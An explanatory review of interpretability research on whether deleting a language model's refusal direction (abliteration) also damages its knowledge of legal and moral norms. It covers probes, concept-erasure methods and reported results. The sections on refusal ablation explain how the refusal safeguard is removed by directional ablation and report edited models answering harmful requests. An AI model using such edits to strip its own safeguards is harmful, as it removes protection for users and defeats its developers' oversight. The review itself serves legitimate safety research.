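# Does Removing a Language Model's Refusal Direction Damage Its Knowledge of Legal and Regulatory Norms?

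## What the question asks and how refusal and norms are measured inside a model

Companies that release language models as chat assistants train them to refuse some requests. Such a model will usually refuse to help a user hide income from the tax authority but explain when income from a second job must be reported on a tax return. Researchers can find and delete a direction in the model's internal activity that drives the refusal. The question is whether deleting it would also make the explanation worse and, more generally, damage whatever the model uses to recall rules, apply them to cases and judge conduct.

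The answer affects what an edited model can be used for. If refusal and knowledge of rules depend on the same internal mechanisms, an edit meant to remove refusal also makes the model less reliable for a taxpayer trying to follow the law. Otherwise, a model that no longer refuses can still identify the laws a user would break by following its advice.

### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and computes lists of numbers for each one. These numbers are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current chat assistants, every token has one running list that each layer reads from and adds to, and researchers call this list the residual stream. It holds 2,048 numbers per token in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, and 4,096 in the larger OLMo-2 7B. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding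 AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the residual stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here h₀ is the token's starting representation, Attn_k is what the attention block in layer k adds (mostly information from other tokens), and MLP_k is what the feed-forward block in that layer adds. Because these terms add up to one list of numbers, a researcher can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of axes and examine which way the point moves when the input changes.

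A direction is an arrow in that space. Many concepts correspond at least roughly to directions, so an activation's position along the arrow indicates how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues consider this a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They also warn that a direction that controls refusal may be only one of several places where a model represents refusal.

Researchers usually find such a direction by taking a difference of means. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran chat models on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations within each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get the refusal direction. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used a slightly different contrast, between requests the model refuses and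 requests it answers. The two contrasts are the same for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, but real models don't do this perfectly.

The arithmetic is easy to follow if the residual stream has two numbers instead of thousands. The activations below are invented.

| Request | Activation | Score along the refusal direction | Score along the perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|---|
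| Hide income from the tax authority | (6, 3) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Steal a neighbour's car | (4, 5) | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| Explain when income must be reported | (3, −1) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Give a recipe for bread | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The two harmful requests average (5, 4) and the two harmless ones average (2, 0). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8). A request's score is the sum of its two numbers multiplied by the matching numbers in this direction, so the first row scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.0. A cut-off of 3.7, halfway between the scores of the group averages, sorts all four requests correctly. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to the refusal direction, and in this small sample it tracks whether the request concerns tax. Directional ablation removes the component of an activation along one chosen direction. Ablating the refusal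 direction would set every score in the third column to zero and leave the fourth column unchanged, so this imaginary model would lose the difference between harmful and harmless requests but keep the topic.

The same method works for other contrasts. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) used ten pairs of texts, in which one text followed a written rule and the other violated it. They subtracted the averages of the two groups to get a direction for compliance.

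A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test what information they carry. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this training as a way to estimate the mutual information between the activations and a label, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A linear probe also has its own direction, along which it separates two classes.

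A probe may reach high accuracy by memorising its training examples, so researchers also train it on random labels and check how much of the accuracy remains. A more serious problem is that the probe is separate from the model and can pick up information the model never uses. Belinkov discusses an experiment in which a probe learned to predict a property of sentences that was useless for the task the model had been trained on. Recovering "this breaks the law" from a model's activations would therefore not show that the model uses that information when it answers a legal question.

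### Four abilities and the cases that separate them

"Knowing the law" can mean several things in a language model. Sadhu and colleagues use an example from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose storage-limitation principle limits how long an organisation may keep personal data. Their example includes a concrete rule that requires deletion within ninety days and a case in which a company kept the data for four hundred days.

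A model shows norm knowledge when it can state the principle or the ninety-day rule. It shows rule application when it decides that four hundred days breaks the rule, and would decide otherwise if the limit were five hundred. Moral judgment is separate from both. If the company kept the records to trace patients who had received a faulty implant, a reader could think it acted well even though it broke the rule. The disposition to follow rules concerns what the model itself does, such as whether it deletes the records on time when it is in charge of the database, and whether it declines when a manager wants help concealing the delay. Refusal is part of this disposition. A model could do well on the other three abilities and still help with the concealment.

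Moral judgment and rule application need different tests. For moral judgment, researchers commonly give the model short ethical dilemmas and compare its choices with human labels. Rule application is harder to isolate because a model can reach the right verdict from the facts alone. For example, four hundred days sounds too long whatever the rule is. *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping the case fixed and deleting the rule, replacing it with one from another field, or changing its "must" to "must not". If the verdict stays the same across all these versions, its accuracy is poor evidence that the model applied the rule.

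Whether an act is illegal, whether it is harmful, whether it is immoral and whether a model refuses to help with it are also four different questions. Driving to work the day after a licence expires is illegal in most places, but it ordinarily injures nobody and few people would call it immoral. Spitefully breaking a promise to visit a dying parent is immoral but legal. Selling cigarettes to adults is legal in most countries and does a great deal of harm.

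Refusal can be separate from all of these. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to the activations of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, it declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Mismatches also occur in unmodified models. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful instructions that models had accepted and harmless ones that they had refused. The activations for these mismatched cases tended to group by whether the request was harmful at the last token of the instruction, but by whether the model refused a few formatting tokens later, at the end of the prompt. Subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones at the earlier token gives a harm direction, which tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful, regardless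 of whether it refuses.

These distinctions limit what any one result can establish about law. The refusal direction comes from a contrast between harmful and harmless requests, so it does not necessarily carry information about legality. If the storage limit rises from ninety days to five hundred, the company's conduct becomes lawful, but its effect on the people in the database stays the same. When only the rule changes, an internal representation of the legal answer therefore has to change, but a representation of harm does not.

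### Four senses of entanglement

Researchers call two representations entangled when they overlap so that changing one changes the other. In practice, they use the term for at least four different measured quantities, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from switching between them.

The geometric sense concerns the angle between two directions. Its cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each of six kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The average cosine between the probes' directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. By this measure the moral concepts are entangled with one another, though still distinct.

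A cosine means little without a comparison to what chance would produce. In the refusal study, Reblitz-Richardson calculated that two unrelated directions in the full activation space of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, would have a typical cosine of 0.012. But at the token just before the model's reply, the activations vary along only about fifteen effective dimensions, and chance can produce a cosine of about 0.41. A cosine of 0.3 at that token could therefore be due to chance, even though it would be far above the typical value for the full space.

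Two representations are entangled in the informational sense when reading one helps to predict the other. This can happen even when their directions are perpendicular. If the table above contained only its first and last rows, the tax request would also be the harmful one, so the refusal score would predict the topic perfectly. A set of training requests would have a similar effect if most of its tax questions concerned evasion. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024), a paper on testing which concepts matter to a model's predictions, proves the general point for activations spread evenly over the surface of a sphere. An activation that scores close to the maximum along one direction must score close to zero along every perpendicular direction, so the scores depend on each other.

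The causal sense concerns what happens after an intervention. Researchers can ablate a direction and watch for effects elsewhere, or use interchange patching, which copies part of the activation from one run into a matched run to see which outputs change. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) constructed a second refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference-of-means one and ablated each in turn while the model processed 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. The edit itself leaves the perpendicular score unchanged, as in the two-number example, but later layers combine their inputs nonlinearly, so the disturbance spreads. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence, under which ablating one direction must not change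 how strongly the other is present at any layer they examine.

If ablation leaves an ability intact, the model may never have used the deleted information, or it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Barez and colleagues make this point about ablation experiments in general.

Behavioural entanglement requires no look inside the model at all. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark for interventions on activations, define it as change in behaviours that the intervention did not target:

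$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

where y_d is the score on untargeted test d before the intervention, the steered score is the one after it, and n is the number of such tests. Squaring the differences means that an improvement counts as much as a decline. The number measures disturbance, which need not be damage.

This definition captures side effects that the others could miss, but it reveals little about their source. For example, the 2026 study *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (abliteration is a popular name for deleting the refusal direction) used a decision task with nothing to refuse, and the original models did not refuse once in 10,800 decisions. Removing refusal still changed how optimistic the decisions were in both model families. It also shifted the models' expressed confidence, in opposite directions in the two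 families. Refusal and decision-making are therefore linked in the models' behaviour here, but it would take a causal experiment to establish whether they share a representation or the edit simply disturbed later processing.

The causal sense matters most for the tax example, because the question is about the effect of deleting the refusal direction. Angles and probes can suggest where to look, while behavioural tests show whether the model's explanation of the reporting rule got worse.

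### Three positions on the question

One position is that refusal is separate from knowledge of norms. Its main support is the finding by Arditi and colleagues that deleting a single direction removes refusal with little effect on other capabilities. The opposing position is that refusal shares representations with normative judgment. Siu and colleagues found evidence for this: suppressing refusal often changed their models' answers to questions of commonsense morality. A more sceptical position, drawing on Sadhu and colleagues' audits of compliance systems, is that nobody has yet isolated a representation of specific rules, so we can't tell whether deleting refusal damages one.

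The closest direct evidence concerns morality. Reblitz-Richardson measured the accuracy of models' moral judgments with and without the refusal direction. Accuracy hardly changed on OLMo-3, but on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, it fell from 0.75 to 0.604. Llama's directions for refusing and for judging were causally linked even though they were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of only 0.08. This is a good reason not to settle the question by geometry. A comparable test on statutes and regulations is missing. The Llama result applies to them only if the model judges legality with the same internal mechanisms it uses for morality, and the examples of the expired licence and the ninety-day rule give some reason to doubt that.

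## How deleting one direction can damage other information

Ablating the refusal direction changes every activation that has a component along it, including those the model computes while explaining a tax rule. Researchers can predict some of the possible damage from arithmetic alone, and they have measured damage directly when erasing other concepts from activations, such as gender, language or part of speech.

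If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, directional ablation replaces an activation h with

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r$$

Here r·h is the activation's score along r, which the edit sets to zero.

### How much of a feature survives

Suppose another feature, such as whether a text describes unlawful conduct, has its own direction f, also of length 1, and that the cosine between f and r is ρ. Ablation turns f into f − ρr, whose squared length is

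$$\|f - \rho r\|^2 = 1 - 2\rho^2 + \rho^2 = 1 - \rho^2$$

A perpendicular feature keeps its full length, and a feature that points the same way as r, or exactly the opposite way, disappears.

The effect on accuracy depends on the size of the remaining signal relative to the noise. Suppose two classes of text have average activations 4 standard deviations apart along f, with equal, normally distributed noise in all directions. The best linear classifier puts its cut-off 2 standard deviations from each average and gets 97.7% of texts right. Ablation shrinks the gap to 4√(1 − ρ²) standard deviations and leaves the noise in the remaining directions unchanged. The best accuracy is then Φ(2√(1 − ρ²)), where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than x standard deviations above its mean.

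| Cosine ρ | Squared length kept | Gap between the classes | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.00 | 97.7% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 3.98 | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 3.46 | 95.8% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 1.74 | 80.8% |

Deleting one direction does little damage to information along another unless the two nearly coincide, and even then a strong feature can remain readable. If two classes started 10 standard deviations apart, a cosine of 0.9 between the directions would still leave 98.5% accuracy. Llama's directions for refusing and for judging have a cosine of 0.08, so ablation would preserve 99.4% of the judging direction's squared length. This formula therefore can't explain the fall in Llama's moral accuracy.

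Deleting a direction r can make a perpendicular feature f harder to read if the noise along the two is correlated. Suppose two classes lie 2 standard deviations apart along f, and the noise along f has a correlation of 0.9 with the noise along r. A classifier that reads only f is right 84.1% of the time. One that also reads r can estimate the noise along f and subtract it, which raises its accuracy to 98.9%. Ablating r removes this correction, so accuracy falls back to 84.1% even though f itself is unchanged.

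### Frozen and refitted probes

The accuracies above are the best that any linear classifier could reach after the edit. A probe trained before the edit can do much worse. Take the row with a cosine of 0.5, and suppose activations in both classes average 5 standard deviations along r. Ablation removes that component, which lowers scores along f by 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on average. It also brings the class averages closer together, so they move from 2 above and 2 below the probe's cut-off to 1 and 4 below it. The old probe then puts nearly everything in the lower class and gets about 56% right. Lowering the cut-off by 2.5 restores the 95.8% in the table.

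Researchers call a probe trained before the edit "frozen" and one retrained on the edited activations "refitted". A frozen probe can also fail when the model records the same fact along both r and a perpendicular direction. If the probe reads only r, ablation reduces its accuracy to chance, but a refitted probe would read the fact from the perpendicular direction.

A language model's later layers are like a frozen probe, because training adapted them to activations that still had their refusal component. If a probe refitted to the ablated model's activations can recover legality, the information has survived, but the model may no longer be able to use it. A frozen probe can fail even when the information is still there, because ablation may have changed how it is encoded.

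### Methods for erasing a concept

Directional ablation belongs to a family of methods for linear concept erasure, which edits activations so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen label. The early methods removed a great deal to achieve this. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the unwanted label.
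2. Delete the direction that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains.
4. Repeat until no classifier beats always guessing the most common class.

"Null It Out" (Ravfogel et al., 2020) used 35 rounds of linear projection to remove gender associations from GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

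INLP may delete more directions than it needs to. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved this for linear regression. There, deleting one direction is enough, namely the covariance between the activations and the label. INLP deletes the weights of the best predictor instead, and these generally point somewhere else. The alternative that they proposed, RLACE, limits the edit to k directions and chooses the projection P and the predictor's weights θ together:

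$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\ \sum_{n} \ell\left(y_n,\ g^{-1}(\theta^\top P h_n)\right)$$

Here y_n is the label of example n, g⁻¹ turns the weighted sum into a prediction, ℓ measures the error, and 𝒫_k is the set of projections that delete k directions. The optimiser alternates between adjusting θ to reduce the error and adjusting P to increase it. The problem has an exact solution for regression, but for classification the set of projections is hard to search, so RLACE searches a larger set that also contains averages of these projections.

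Mean projection is much simpler because it deletes the difference between the two class averages in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared it with 35 rounds of INLP on the same gender task. Mean projection hid the label from linear classifiers about as well as INLP did, and it changed the nearest neighbours of fewer words. INLP did better on one standard test of biased word associations.

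The refusal direction is also a difference of means, so ablating it is a case of mean projection. In the previous section's invented table of four requests, ablation moves the averages of the harmful and harmless requests to the same point, (1.28, −0.96). *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average activation. Ablation therefore erases the harmful–harmless label completely for linear classifiers, but only at the layer and token where researchers computed the averages, and only for requests like those they used.

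Many edits can make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least on average:

$$h' = h - W^{+} P_{W\Sigma_{hz}} W\,(h - \mu)$$

Here μ is the average activation and Σ_hz is the covariance between the activations and the unwanted label z. The matrix W rescales and rotates the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, and W⁺ reverses this. Between those two steps, P_{WΣ_hz} picks out the part that is linearly related to the label, which the formula then subtracts. For a label with two classes whose averages differ by δ, and for activations with an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula reduces to

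$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

LEACE and mean projection thus move an activation along the same line, but by different amounts. If δ lies along the first of two axes, mean projection replaces the first number with zero, while LEACE replaces it with the best linear estimate from the second number. The estimate adds no information because it is computed entirely from the second number, but it gives a frozen reader an input closer to those it was trained on and avoids the shift of 2.5 in the earlier example.

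*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves a general version of this point. If two projections delete the same directions, linear classifiers refitted on their outputs without a penalty on large weights make identical predictions. The choice between mean projection and LEACE therefore matters mainly for components that are not retrained after the deletion, such as a language model's later layers.

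Their own method also protects information about a chosen task. They called it SPLICE in an early version, and later work such as *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) uses the name SPLINCE. It looks for the smallest edit P that meets two conditions:

$$P\,\Sigma_{hz} = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\,\Sigma_{hy} = \Sigma_{hy}$$

If z is refusal and y is legality, the edit would remove the linear relation between activations and refusal while leaving the activations' covariance with legality unchanged. No such edit exists if the covariance vectors for refusal and legality lie along the same line.

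Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) proved in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that a linear edit which deletes one direction and fully preserves another at cosine ρ must stretch some inputs by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 at a cosine of 0.9. In the earlier example, this edit would keep the classes 4 original standard deviations apart but raise the noise along f to 2.3 times its old size, so the best accuracy would still be 80.8%. A frozen reader would receive the signal at its usual strength, but with more noise.

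| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear erasure, if it runs until every new classifier fails | How many directions it deletes, and what else they carried |
| RLACE | An exact solution for regression | Exact erasure in classification, where the search is approximate |
| Mean projection | Exact linear erasure of a two-class label | How much it disturbs frozen readers |
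| LEACE | Exact linear erasure with the smallest average squared change | Whether that small change falls on something important |
| SPLINCE | Exact linear erasure and unchanged covariance with one chosen task | Accuracy on that task, and information about all other tasks |

None of these methods prevents a nonlinear classifier from recovering the label. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) tries to prevent this with a projection that makes the classes' entire distributions match, whereas LEACE matches only their averages. Deleting more directions makes the distributions easier to match but removes more of the other information. Stronger erasure can also backfire. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) found that this could happen with every quadratic erasure method it tested, whereas LEACE reliably made features harder to learn.

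### Overlapping directions and correlated labels

The cosine between two directions describes how a model arranges its activations, so it can differ from the correlation between the corresponding labels in a set of examples. A researcher can collect requests in which harm and illegality are unrelated, and the model may still represent them along overlapping directions. The tax example in the previous section showed the reverse, with perpendicular directions and correlated labels. The two measures are not entirely separate in practice, because unbalanced requests can tilt the estimated refusal direction towards illegality.

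When two labels are correlated, erasing all information about one limits how accurately the other can be predicted, whichever projection is used. Suppose that 40 of 50 harmful requests and 10 of 50 harmless ones describe illegal conduct. If an edit removes all information about harm, any classifier that uses only the edited activations must label the same share of each group illegal. If it labels n requests illegal in each group, it makes at least |n − 40| + |n − 10| errors, which is never less than 30. Its accuracy on legality therefore can't exceed 70%, even if the original activations allowed perfect classification. Perfect classification is impossible after the edit because it would also reveal whether a request was harmful 80% of the time.

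Linear erasure does milder damage. It makes the average of any linear score equal for harmful and harmless requests. A score that was exactly 1 for illegal requests and 0 for legal ones would average 0.8 among the harmful requests and 0.2 among the harmless ones, so no linear score can reproduce the legality label exactly after erasure. A linear score could still fall on the correct side of a cut-off for all 100 requests. The correlation alone therefore can't establish whether deleting the refusal direction reduces legal accuracy, which has to be measured.

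### What researchers have measured

In this literature, INLP does the most damage to other information. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can put weight on a correlated feature even when the intended concept alone would give it perfect accuracy. This happens if the correlated feature helps separate the hardest examples, because using it leaves a wider margin between the classes. Deleting the probe's direction then also removes part of the correlated feature.

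To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted concept never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it and removing it should not have affected them. In one task, the classifier had to detect whether a sentence contained a number word, and the concept to remove was sentence length. Removing length with INLP eventually reduced accuracy to chance (50%), and did so faster when the task and concept labels were more strongly correlated. The same happened on a real data set where the task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts another and the concept was the presence of negation words, except when the labels were uncorrelated. On two Twitter data sets, accuracy fell below 60% whenever the labels were correlated.

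Stopping early did not solve the problem. When the labels agreed 80% of the time, the number-word classifier had come to depend on sentence length by the time its accuracy began to fall. Changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. A drop in accuracy after INLP is therefore poor evidence that a model was using the deleted concept.

The classifiers in these experiments were frozen, so the measured drops could partly reflect a failure to read information that was still present. With enough rounds, though, INLP deletes the information itself. Refusal ablation deletes only one direction, so these results warn that it could damage information correlated with refusal, but they can't be used to estimate how much.

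Methods can differ greatly in how many directions they delete. *LEACE* describes an experiment on removing part-of-speech information from the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google. After twenty rounds of INLP had deleted 360 dimensions, a linear classifier could still do better than guessing the most common tag. LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, and a linear classifier could then do no better than that guess.

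A second experiment in *LEACE* is closer to refusal ablation, because it edits a working language model whose layers stay frozen. It erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B and measured the error in predicting text, in bits per byte. LEACE raised the error from 0.69 to 1.73. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), an orthogonal projection that is equivalent to mean projection for two-class labels, raised it to 3.24, which is worse than the 2.90 expected from predicting tokens by their frequency alone. Deleting random directions had no visible effect.

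Like SAL, directional ablation does not centre the activations or adjust for correlations between features. Some of the damage after refusal ablation could therefore come from the crudeness of the edit, even if refusal and legal judgment share no representation. Comparing refusal ablation with LEACE could reveal this, but comparing it with the removal of a random direction would not, as the LLaMA result illustrates.

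Holstege and colleagues found a similar pattern for information that people would want to keep. They gave Llama models the beginnings of sentences about people in various professions and measured how much the choice between "he" and "she" depended on stereotype (as with plumbers) and on fact (a waitress is a woman). They then erased the stereotype from the last layer using three methods, which all reduced its influence by about the same amount. In the original Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in the factual score multiplied the odds of "he" by 19.0. This multiplier fell to 3.5 after SAL, 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLINCE. In Llama 2 7B, SPLINCE raised it from 15.7 to 24.3. Although SPLINCE keeps a covariance unchanged, it evidently still changed how much the factual information influenced both models' choice of pronoun.

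Erasure can also be nearly harmless, and in one experiment on legal texts it made the content of cases easier to compare. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used summaries of leading decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which exist in German, French and Italian. They turned each summary into an embedding, a single vector meant to capture its content, and used LEACE to erase information about which language it was in. They then checked whether the closest vector to a summary in one language belonged to the same case in another. For German and French, the share of correct matches rose from 18% to 75% with E5-base, a medium-sized embedding model, and from 30% to 85% with the larger E5-large.

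Fan and colleagues also tested whether erasure harms unrelated tasks, using different erasers. One removed the difference between US congressional bills and newspaper articles, and the other removed the difference between LexisNexis and Wikipedia summaries of US Supreme Court cases. They applied both to two embedding models and tested the models on five legal search tasks, including finding relevant statutes and answering questions about consumer contracts. On a scale from 0 to 1, no score fell by more than 0.009 or rose by more than 0.021. Deleting the direction of greatest variation, which is found without labels, drastically lowered scores on the same tasks.

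These results support only limited optimism about removing the refusal direction. In the Swiss data, the language of a summary has little to do with the content of the case, because the court's decisions appear in all three languages. Harm and illegality are much more closely related. The tests also compare finished embeddings, so no later layers process the edited activations. Finally, finding a relevant statute does not require deciding whether somebody broke it.

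Deleting one feature's direction can also damage a statistically independent feature. Samanta and colleagues studied small networks that compress 16 features into 4 numbers and then reconstruct them. They gave two statistically independent features, A and B, exactly opposite directions. Deleting B's direction reduced detection of B to chance, as intended, but also more than doubled the error in reconstructing A, from 0.0203 to 0.0457. LEACE did little better, with an error of 0.0440. Because A and B lie on the same line, any linear edit that deletes B also deletes A.

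Such sharing can arise during training. When Samanta and colleagues let networks learn their own directions, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 13 of 240 runs. This rose to 116 of 240 when the two features never appeared together, although that also made each feature rarer. The result shows that balancing the data can remove the correlation between two labels and still leave their features on the same line. These are toy networks, so it doesn't establish that language models store refusal and legality this way.

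In the same networks, a feature can also seem to be gone when it is not. Samanta and colleagues trained the output weights to remove B from the output without changing the compressed numbers. Detection of B fell to chance (0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect), and the error for A did not change. Restoring one number in the output layer, B's bias, raised detection from 0.504 to 0.820. When training could change the compression step too, a linear probe for B scored only 0.511, but a more flexible probe built from decision trees scored 0.722. An edited language model that stops giving correct legal answers could likewise still contain the information needed to give them.

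## The case that refusal is separate from knowledge of norms

Developers first train a base model to predict text, including statutes, court reports, crime news and arguments about ethics. They then train it on examples of good replies, which turns it into a chat assistant that refuses some requests. On the view that refusal is separate from knowledge of norms, this second stage adds little more than a switch between answering and refusing. The switch would depend on information already in the base model, such as the fact that hiding income is illegal, and that information would remain if the switch were removed.

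Zhao and colleagues relate their work to a more general form of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that models gain most of their knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly shapes the form of their answers. Experiments in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) are consistent with this hypothesis. Probes could already separate harmful from harmless requests in base models. In the chat versions, the feed-forward blocks wrote refusal into the residual stream more strongly than in the base models, and more specifically for harmful requests.

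If refusal is separate from knowledge of norms, researchers should be able to remove refusal without lowering a model's scores on knowledge tests. They should also find models that internally represent a request as harmful but answer it anyway. They have observed both, but mostly with tests that reveal little about knowledge of law.

### Turning refusal off and on

The modern form of the argument began with Arditi and colleagues, who tested 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They first tested whether the refusal direction is necessary for refusal by ablating it and giving each model 100 harmful instructions. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and used a separate classifier to judge whether the reply was safe. In Llama-3 8B, the share of replies with a refusal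 phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share the classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%.

To test whether the direction is sufficient to cause refusal, they added it to the activations for 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that the direction controls refusal in these models, but neither shows whether it also has other effects.

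Other checks suggest that the edit is fairly precise. The edited Llama-3 8B could still write "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when asked to repeat that sentence, so ablation had not just blocked the words. Its replies to a sample of everyday requests were almost the same as before. Across the 13 models, the error in predicting ordinary web text changed by −0.017 to +0.027, from starting values of about 1.9 to 6.0. Erasing part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B, described in the previous section, did far more damage.

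The side effects are small partly because Arditi and colleagues rejected candidate directions whose ablation changed a model's predictions on harmless instructions too much. This is a sensible way to isolate refusal, but it would not have excluded a direction that also helped the model judge whether conduct was lawful, because the harmless instructions were tasks like parsing a sentence or writing a Memorial Day speech.

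One exchange shows how such damage could escape notice. Arditi and colleagues gave Llama-3 8B five requests and asked which it should accept. The original and edited versions both rejected the same three, including one for instructions for a petrol bomb. The reason in the original's answer was that giving such instructions is illegal and potentially dangerous. The reason in the edited version's answer was that this was a factual question and not a request for a creative response. A single exchange is weak evidence, but a test that scored only verdicts would have recorded no change.

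### What the benchmark scores include

Arditi and colleagues compared each model with its edited version on six standard benchmarks. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average change over 13 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | −0.5 | −2.0 to +0.2 |
| ARC | School science | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.7 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | −0.8 | −6.3 to +1.5 |
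| WinoGrande | Working out whom or what a sentence refers to | −0.3 | −1.3 to +0.7 |
| TinyHellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 0.0 | −2.5 to +3.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | −3.2 | −5.9 to −1.0 |

On the first five benchmarks, most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The main exceptions were Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, and Yi 34B, which lost 1.4 on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande.

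MMLU is the most relevant of the six. Its 57 subjects include professional law, international law and jurisprudence. It also has questions on ethics, including a set about whether a character in a short scenario did something clearly wrong. Arditi and colleagues did not report scores for these subjects separately, and the overall score can hide a large change in a few of them. If every subject counts equally, a ten-point fall in each of the three law subjects, with no change elsewhere, would lower the overall score by 10 × 3/57, or about 0.5 points, which is the average fall they measured. Nothing suggests that the loss was concentrated in law, but the published scores can't rule it out.

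TruthfulQA is the exception to the general pattern, since all 13 models did worse on it after the edit. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions, in categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, are close to the kind that models refuse. For a question about why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B produced a denial that the government does so. The edited version produced a statement that there was no definitive proof, followed by reasons for a cover-up.

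The explanation is plausible, but the result is still relevant to law. TruthfulQA has a category of legal questions, which Arditi and colleagues did not score separately either. People who ask about law often start from a false premise, such as the belief that undercover police officers must identify themselves when asked. A model that has become more willing to accept false premises would give worse legal advice even if it still knew the correct rule. On the separation view, this would be a change in how the model responds to users, not a loss of knowledge.

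### Registering harm without refusing

Zhao and colleagues looked for separation inside unedited models. As the first section described, they found that activations group by whether the instruction is harmful at the instruction's last token, and by whether the model refuses at the prompt's last token. The formatting tokens between these two points carry no information about the request, but they found that chat models refuse harmful instructions much less often without them. The decision to refuse therefore seems to form, at least in some cases, after the model has processed the whole request and represented it as harmful.

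The harm and refusal directions were also nearly orthogonal in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. The harm direction varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did. This pattern would be expected if many specific judgments of harm fed into one general mechanism for refusing.

Despite this difference, adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the two directions should push the answer in opposite ways. They described a request to the model and asked whether the request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as an answer. For a request to make a cake, the normal answer is "No". Adding the harm direction changed it to "Certainly", as if the cake were dangerous. Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it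 should also have produced "Certainly".

In this test, "No" can mean that a request is harmless, but it also resembles the start of a refusal. When the request was to make a bomb, the normal answer was "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed it to "No". This is further evidence that the direction does not simply represent harm, since a stronger harm signal should have made "Certainly" more likely. But it also means that changing the refusal signal can make a model give the wrong answer to a question about harm. Discussing the result, Zhao and colleagues suggested that the direction mostly encodes a tendency to produce refusal words. They expected that if the model could answer freely, some replies would decline to answer and others would still amount to "No". The experiment can't show whether the model still represented the bomb request as harmful when it answered "No".

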